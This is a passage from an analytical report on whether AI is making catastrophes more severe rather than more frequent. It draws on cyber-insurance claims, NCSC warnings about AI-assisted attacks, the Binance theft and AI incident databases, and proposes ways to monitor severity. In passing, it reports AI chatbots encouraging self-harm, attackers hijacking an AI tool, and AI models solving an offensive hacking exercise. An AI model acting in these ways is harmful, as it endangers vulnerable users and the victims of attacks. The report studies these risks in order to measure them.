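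|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 49.6 | 6.3% | 3.1 | $846,000 |
| Second half of 2024 | 38.6 | 7.2% | 2.8 | $907,000 |
| First half of 2025 | 33.7 | 7.3% | 2.5 | $784,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | 40.5 | 6.3% | 2.6 | $477,000 |
| First half of 2026 | 45.9 | 3.4% | 1.6 | $470,000 |

In the last year of the table, claims became 36 percent more frequent, while claims with a loss became 37 percent less frequent. Much of the increase came from lawsuits over the wrongful collection of data, which usually cost little. The average loss also fell, but that is weak evidence of a lighter tail because a few cases largely determine the average. Extortion accounts for 5.8 percent of claims but 73 percent of losses.

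Attacks on shared suppliers have an even larger effect. Incidents at vendors caused 81.5 percent of Resilience's losses in the first half of 2024 and 2.3 percent two years later. In the later period, no supplier attack disrupted many clients at once for weeks. Another attack of that kind could reverse the trend within six months. Zeller and Scherer model such systemic events separately from incidents that affect one company.

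Other insurers report conflicting trends in severity. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) found that the number of claims in the first half of 2025 was about the same as a year earlier, but severity had fallen by more than half. Claims above €1 million were about 30 percent less frequent. Beinsure's *US Cyber Insurance Market Grows as Large-Business Claim Severity Doubles* (2026) reports that the average claim for large American businesses doubled to $4.4 million in 2025. Coker's *Average Cyber Insurance Losses Increase Despite Fewer Claims* (2026) reports that the insurer Chubb had fewer claims that year, but they were more expensive at both medium-sized and large companies.

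Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* attributes the increase partly to business interruption and partly to lawsuits over breaches and privacy. Severity is lower in Europe, largely because such lawsuits add little to the cost there. The same attack can therefore become more expensive because of lawsuits. AXA XL's *Cyber claims analysis report* finds that large claims became more severe from 2013 to 2023, partly because of changes in policy limits and in the amount clients pay themselves. Ransomware claims became more severe, and other data-breach claims less so.

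Insurers' loss ratio, which is losses as a share of premiums, can rise even when claims become neither more frequent nor larger. According to *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026), domestic insurers in the American market received 20 percent more claims in 2025, but policies grew by 33 percent, so claims per policy fell by about 10 percent. The loss ratio rose from 48.7 to 53 percent while domestic premiums grew by 5.3 percent, which means that losses rose by roughly 15 percent. Because losses grew less than the number of claims did, the average claim probably did not grow, and falling prices help to explain the higher ratio.

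American internet-crime losses were high in 2024 while complaints were moderating. Green, in *Cyber losses hit $16 billion, but most programs still reflect outdated risk*, similarly interprets this as a shift from volume to severity. But phishing produces the most complaints and investment fraud some of the largest losses, so a change in the mix of crimes could produce the same pattern.

### More attacks in late 2026

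On 3 November 2026 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that an unprecedented rise in incidents could come within months. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation of software flaws increase to match the number being discovered. Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

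In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) attributes the rise to software built for testing a company's defences, which attackers combine with cheap AI models. These tools work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers, and they cost little to run. The NCSC found that they exploit no new weaknesses and give the typical attacker no new capability. This is evidence of a higher event rate, though the agency gave no figures for the number of attacks or the damage.

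Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) also reports more incidents at businesses. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate was therefore about eight times as high. Many of the breaches may have involved AI. However, a single attack on a supplier can lead many companies to file reports, so the number of separate attacks may have grown by less. The figures also don't show whether the average breach became larger.

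Claims data can't yet show how much AI has added to losses. Resilience found no losses from AI-specific attacks, such as the misuse of AI agents, in the first half of 2026. But it attributes 85 percent of losses to deception of employees, which AI can make more convincing. The insurer Allianz also regards confirmed AI losses as only a small part of all AI losses because many are claimed under other types of insurance, as Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*.

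### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to a November report in The Record. The theft was about four times as large as the $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, which was a record at the time.

A loss of this size is less surprising than it seems if the tail is as heavy as Eling and colleagues estimate. With α = 0.9, the chance that a theft at least as large as Bybit's is also at least as large as Binance's is 4.2^(−0.9), or 27 percent. Growth in the number of attacks also makes new records likely. If incidents double every two years, half of all incidents so far happened in the last two years, so the largest has a 50 percent chance of being among them even if severity hasn't changed.

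The theft is only slight evidence for a heavier tail. Among losses above $10 million, a $6.3 billion loss multiplies the odds of α = 0.8 against α = 0.9 by 1.7. An analyst who tests for a change because of a record loss also has to allow for having chosen the date after seeing the loss. A change in shape would show in many losses across the upper tail, including those well below the record.

It is also unclear how much AI contributed. Futurism's account of Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Binance also held so many assets in one place that a successful attack by any method could have taken billions of dollars.

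## Could AI make catastrophes worse without making them more frequent?

AI could make catastrophes worse without making them more frequent if it makes harm grow faster or harder to stop. Counting events would not reveal a small change of this kind. AI's clearest effect on cyberattacks so far is on their frequency, and no record yet shows that AI has raised the share of events that become very large.

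### Growth until something stops it

Suppose the harm from an event starts at x_min and grows exponentially at rate g, so that after time t it has reached x_min × e^(gt). Suppose also that at every moment the event has the same chance of ending, at rate μ, because someone patches the software or isolates the patients. The chance that it lasts longer than t is e^(−μt). To exceed size x it must last longer than ln(x/x_min)/g, so

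P(X > x) = e^(−μ ln(x/x_min)/g) = (x/x_min)^(−μ/g).

This is a power law with α = μ/g. Newman credits the mechanism to Reed and Hughes, who suggested that it might explain the sizes of cities and incomes. The formula doesn't contain the event rate λ, so α can change while λ stays the same.

The following table applies it to the example of 10 events a year, assuming that every event begins with 100 deaths.

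| Time for deaths to double | Average time until the event stops | α | Average wait for a 100,000-death event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 34.6 hours | 1.0 | 100 years |
| 21.6 hours | 34.6 hours | 0.9 | 50 years |
| 21.6 hours | 31.2 hours | 1.0 | 100 years |
| 12 hours | 34.6 hours | 0.5 | 3 years |

In the second row, growth is 11 percent faster, which doubles the risk of a 100,000-death event even though no extra events occur. In the third row, responders also stop events at an 11 percent higher rate, which brings α back to 1.0. If AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally, events unfold faster but their sizes stay the same. So evidence that attacks have accelerated isn't enough to show that the tail has become heavier.

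Beare and Toda (2020), in *On the emergence of a power law in the distribution of COVID-19 cases*, checked the mathematics against the early spread of the disease in 2,121 American counties. In March 2020 cases grew by about 18 percent a day, regardless of how many a county already had, and the virus had reached some counties much earlier than others. Beare and Toda calculated an α of 0.936 from the growth rates and the ages of the outbreaks, and estimated 0.930 directly from the case numbers. The direct estimate has a standard error of 0.08, so the match is this close partly by luck. The study supports the link between exponential growth and a power law, but it doesn't test containment, because the outbreaks were still growing.

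Their version of the formula also allows growth to vary from day to day, and this variation alone makes the tail heavier. If the growth and stopping rates are both 0.2 a day, α is 1.0. If growth still averages 0.2 but has a daily standard deviation of 0.2, α falls to about 0.92. AI could therefore increase the risk of a catastrophe by making the growth of events more erratic, even if they grew no faster on average.

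Clauset, Young and Gleditsch proposed a similar model for terrorism in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*. The potential severity of an attack grows exponentially while its planners prepare, and the chance that they get to carry it out falls exponentially. (Their printed formula inverts the ratio of the two rates, but the model as they describe it gives α = μ/g.) The power law in attack sizes doesn't prove this mechanism, because *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) derives a power law from a model in which terrorist cells merge and break up.

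The result depends on exponential growth. If a factory leaks poison at a constant rate until someone closes a valve, extreme events are much rarer than under a power law, and a faster leak only multiplies the size of every event by the same factor. Growth slows when a virus runs out of people or computers to infect, which cuts off the tail. If larger events provoke a stronger response, μ rises with size and the tail is thinner than the formula predicts.

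### How AI could make the tail heavier

Faster spread would raise g. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals' average breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first computer to others on the network, fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes how attackers have also become quicker at passing access to one another. They also target backup systems more precisely, which could lower μ as well, because damaged backups slow recovery.

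On the containment side, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time intruders go undetected (dwell time) rose from 11 to 14 days in 2025. If all intrusions lasted longer in the same proportion and damage kept growing at the same rate, μ would have fallen by 21 percent, taking α from, say, 1.0 to 0.79. But Mandiant describes criminals and spies moving in opposite directions, with criminals aiming for immediate damage and spies trying to stay hidden for as long as possible. The longer median could therefore come entirely from the spies.

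None of these figures measures how fast the damage grows. An intruder who reaches a second computer sooner may still need weeks to find anything worth stealing. The figures also come from companies that sell security services, and they cover only the attacks those companies saw.

More capable weapons could raise the maximum harm an attack can cause. Suppose the available weapons limit any attack to 10,000 deaths. In the example with α = 1.0, one attack every ten years reaches that limit. If AI helps someone build a weapon that can kill up to a million people, one attack every ten years still reaches 10,000 deaths, but one in ten of those now exceeds 100,000. The frequency of attacks with fewer than 10,000 deaths stays the same, so only the tail changes, and such changes take the longest to detect.

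However, a more powerful weapon doesn't always lower α. In the terrorism data, attacks with explosives killed or injured 19 people on average, compared with 4 for firearms, but α was similar for both, at about 1.5 and 1.4. Chemical and biological attacks had an α of about 0.5, which would make very severe attacks far more common among them, but that estimate comes from only 19 attacks, and the data overstate the severity of the largest. Chemical and biological attacks made up 0.2 percent of all attacks, so if AI doubled their number, the total would rise by only 0.2 percent.

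There is now direct evidence that AI has become more capable of cyberattacks. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) appeared on 1 December, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the designers had planted no flaw for the models to find. A test like this shows what an attacker could do with such a model, but not whether attackers would use it to cause larger losses or just more of them.

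Third, many systems can fail together because they share a model. Suppose 1,000 companies each have an AI failure once a century on average, which makes ten separate failures a year. Now suppose a tenth of these failures come from flaws in a model the companies share, and each flaw hits 100 companies at once. Each company still has one failure a century on average. The number of separate events falls from ten a year to about nine, but once a century, on average, 100 companies fail on the same day.

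Here the count falls while the worst case gets worse, and no company could detect the change from its own history. Incident records may not reveal it either. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclose to investors. It links each incident to the provider and deployer of the AI system, but not to the supplier of an underlying general-purpose model. This didn't affect the paper's results, but a record that omits the supplier could list failures from one flawed model as unrelated incidents at different companies.

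### Cheaper attacks and better defences

Other effects of AI would mainly change the event rate. The cheap software behind the recent rise in British incidents lets more people attack more targets. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers it "highly likely" that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency. Greater efficiency should mostly raise λ, while greater speed could raise g, so the same tools may change both. Less skilled attackers who add only small incidents can make the tail look thinner without lowering the risk of a catastrophe.

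AI also helps defenders. Martin quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that AI lets people find and fix software flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in a month. Patching a flaw before an attack lowers λ, and patching it during one raises μ. If responders stopped events at an 11 percent higher rate and growth stayed the same, α would rise from 1.0 to 1.11, and the average wait for a 100,000-death event would increase from 100 years to about 215. Small improvements in containment therefore affect the risk as much as small increases in growth.

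A fix only helps once users install it, which is why the NCSC wants organisations to patch within hours and expose fewer systems to the internet. Attackers can also learn from a published fix where the flaw was. Faster discovery of flaws favours whichever side acts on it first, and that could differ between a large cloud provider and a small hospital.

### Could such a change stay hidden?

The argument that it could has three premises:

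1. AI changes the tail of the distribution more than the number of events.
2. People judge the risk by counting events.
3. Too few large events occur to reveal the change in time.

The terrorism study offers some support for the first premise, because it found that frequency and severity can have different causes. It tested political and economic factors that other researchers had used to explain how many attacks a country suffers, and almost none of them explained how many people each attack kills. Its model predicted fewer than 10 deaths for every attack, although one attack in the data killed 2,749 people. A technology could likewise change severity without changing frequency much.

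But faster growth leaves the count unchanged only if it begins at or above the size where counting begins. Suppose events enter the record at 100 deaths, and 1,000 events a year start with a single death. With α = 1.0, ten of them reach 100 deaths. If α falls to 0.9, about 16 do. A test could detect this change from the count with about six years of data on each side of it, compared with 141 years if every event began at 100 deaths. A scale change would also raise the count.

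The evidence from cyberattacks doesn't fit the first premise well either. CrowdStrike reports an 89 percent rise in AI-enabled attacks, and British and Japanese agencies have also seen more incidents.

Even a rising count can understate the increase in danger. If λ doubles from 10 to 20 a year and α also falls from 1.0 to 0.9, the average wait for a 100,000-death event drops from 100 years to 25. Someone who looked only at the count would expect it to drop to 50. This weaker version of the argument is easier to defend because it doesn't require the number of events to stay the same.

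The second premise is partly true. Press reports mostly give incident counts. Booth (2026), for example, reports in TIME that AI incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, also conclude that monitoring of AI harms relies on raw counts. Clauset and colleagues point out that scholars of war know much more about how wars begin and end than about how they become large.

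Insurers, however, have always tracked the size of claims, because their solvency depends on it. Looking only at counts can cause false alarm as well as complacency. Official reports in the early 2000s described a dramatic increase in terrorism, but it was mainly in less severe attacks. Large attacks came 6.9 days apart on average between 1977 and 1997, and 5.3 days apart between 1998 and 2006. Both figures varied by about four days, so the difference is small compared with that variation.

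The third premise holds if the sizes of past events are the only evidence, since detecting a fall in α from 1.0 to 0.9 takes about 1,400 events on each side. A test that takes decades would also work only if AI stayed the same throughout. But observers can follow an epidemic from week to week or a war from year to year and see whether it escalates faster than earlier ones did, without waiting for the final death toll. Near misses can show which safeguards failed. Tests can reveal a dangerous new capability before anyone has used it, as the British hacking exercise did.

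Knowing the mechanism also helps. Someone who knows that hospitals have all adopted the same AI model can foresee that they could all fail at once, without having seen it happen. This evidence is less precise than a long record because it gives no probability, but it is available earlier.

People who rely on counts and wait for statistical proof could therefore miss a modest worsening, but this argument gives no reason to believe that one is under way. A record with no visible change in severity is almost equally likely whether α has stayed at 1.0 or recently fallen to 0.9, so it isn't evidence of a hidden change. Evidence for a real change has to come from measurements of growth and containment, which so far are indirect and mixed.

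### What AI incident databases record

Two public databases collect news reports of harm from AI. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers, listed 1,460 incidents. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could have led to harm. The monitor uses AI to sort news articles. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), researchers had not agreed on what counts as an AI incident as of July 2025.

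A rise in either total can come from more harm per use, more use, or more reporting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how reporting can distort the trend in both directions, because public interest in AI leads journalists to report more incidents, but they later become less likely to cover ordinary failures as these grow familiar. A few people can also strongly influence the count, since 123 named contributors supplied 84 percent of submissions to the AI Incident Database. *Whose Risks Count?* adds that media-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

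The way each database groups articles can make one kind of change look like the other. The OECD's monitor compares articles only within a four-day window, so it may record a story several times if the story stays in the news for weeks. Severe incidents usually attract longer coverage, so an increase in severity could look like an increase in frequency. The AI Incident Database sometimes puts a cluster of related events in one entry, which could make an increase in frequency look like an increase in severity.

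Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate use from harm for one type of incident, in which a person seeks support about suicide or self-harm and an AI chatbot encourages the act or fails to discourage it. They compared 2024 with 2025 in the United States.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
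| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.55 |

The number of database entries rose sixfold, while the estimated rate of harmful responses almost halved. The estimates assume that figures published by OpenAI apply to every chatbot, and the researchers calculate only a 59 percent probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell. Their method also treats all harmful responses alike, whether or not anyone was hurt, so it measures frequency per conversation rather than severity. To find a change in severity, an analyst would have to apply the method separately to minor and serious outcomes. For cyberattacks, the researchers could not reach a classification because attackers don't report failed attempts.

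MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to score the severity of each entry in the AI Incident Database, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), on ten types of harm. According to MIT, the number of incidents with moderate or high scores on several types almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. If the total number of incidents grew by 50 percent that year, as Booth's figures suggest, the share with such scores rose by up to a third. MIT also reports that ratings of toxic and malicious content have become more severe over the past seven years.

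That could be a real increase in severity, or journalists may have become more selective about which incidents they cover. The severity scores are also uncertain. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the experts' final ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but that is a low standard. Models can also bunch their scores in a narrow part of the scale. MIT plans to switch to a different model and re-rate every incident, which is the right approach because using the new model only for new incidents could create a false trend.

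A five-point scale also gives little information about the tail. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used a version of the tracker with 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of them scored 1 and only ten scored 5. Two incidents can both score 5 even if one costs a hundred times as much as the other, so nobody can estimate α from these ratings. With so few incidents scoring 5, even a doubling in their frequency would be hard to detect.

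Giudici and colleagues measure how unevenly incidents are spread over the five scores, and suggest that the most uneven types of harm may deserve closer examination. Environmental harm ranks first. But MIT found only one incident with a direct environmental score above 1, so the high value reflects the large number of negligible incidents. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't mean greater severity. Environmental harm ranks last on a separate measure of how far scores lean towards the severe end.

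New laws will fill few of these gaps. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but authorities don't have to publish the reports. California and, from 2027, New York require reports from only a few leading AI developers, and only about catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a system. These rules cover the largest events but omit the small ones, which provide most of the information about α.

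### What to monitor

The simplest addition to a count of events is a running chart of log severity. For each event whose severity x exceeds a fixed threshold x_min, an analyst records ln(x/x_min) and plots the average over the last 50 or 100 such events. As before, this average estimates 1/α, so a rise suggests a heavier tail.

A cumulative chart reacts faster. It keeps a running total, to which each new event adds the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihood of its size under a lower α and under the old α. The total resets to zero whenever it falls below zero, and the chart raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. In the example of 10 events a year, with a limit that allows one false alarm a century, the chart would detect a fall in α from 1.0 to 0.9 after about 22 years on average, and a fall to 0.7 after four or five.

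This is much sooner than the 141 years on each side that a conventional test would need, but the alarm is weaker evidence, because the chance of an alarm within 22 years is about 20 percent even without any change. An alarm is a reason to investigate, and an investigation can use evidence that isn't in the chart. The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows the old α exactly, which would take a very long record.

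*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* contains a chart of this general type, showing that the average log severity of attacks over a moving two-year window stayed fairly stable for almost 40 years. However, a change confined to the largest attacks has little effect on such an average. Changes in recording can also mislead. In the same study, the estimated α rose from about 1.0 to about 1.5 after the database began including many more domestic attacks in 1998. A monitor should therefore also plot the number of events above several thresholds and mark every date on which the recording rules changed.

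Growth and containment times can provide earlier warning than event sizes alone. Most of the noise in sizes comes from chance differences in how long events last, and measuring growth directly removes it. If doubling times vary between events with a standard deviation of half their average, detecting 11 percent faster growth takes about 350 events on each side instead of 1,400. If the standard deviation is a quarter of the average, it takes about 90. Detecting a change in containment times takes as many events as detecting a change in α, because containment times vary as widely as the logarithms of event sizes. But organisations can add to the containment data by staging harmless attacks and timing the response.

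A small rise in the average growth rate can hide a large rise in the frequency of the deadliest events. Suppose that one event in ten starts growing twice as fast, so that its α is 0.5, while the rest stay at 1.0. Average growth rises by only 10 percent, but 100,000-death events become four times as frequent. If all events had grown 10 percent faster instead, 100,000-death events would have become slightly less than twice as frequent. The monitor should therefore track the fastest-growing events separately, though there will be fewer of them to measure.

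The definitions of these times also need to stay fixed. The start of an event could mean the moment an intruder enters, damage begins or someone notices, and better detection can move the recorded start earlier without any change in the attack. Capability tests can't measure further progress once AI models can solve the hardest exercise, so testers have to keep building harder ones.

Joint failures need a separate check because growth rates in ordinary incidents give little warning of them. Incident reports could name the underlying model and its version, and regulators could record how many hospitals, banks or power companies depend on each one. The regulators' counts would show growing concentration before any failure, but not how likely a shared flaw is or whether the organizations' other safeguards would contain it.
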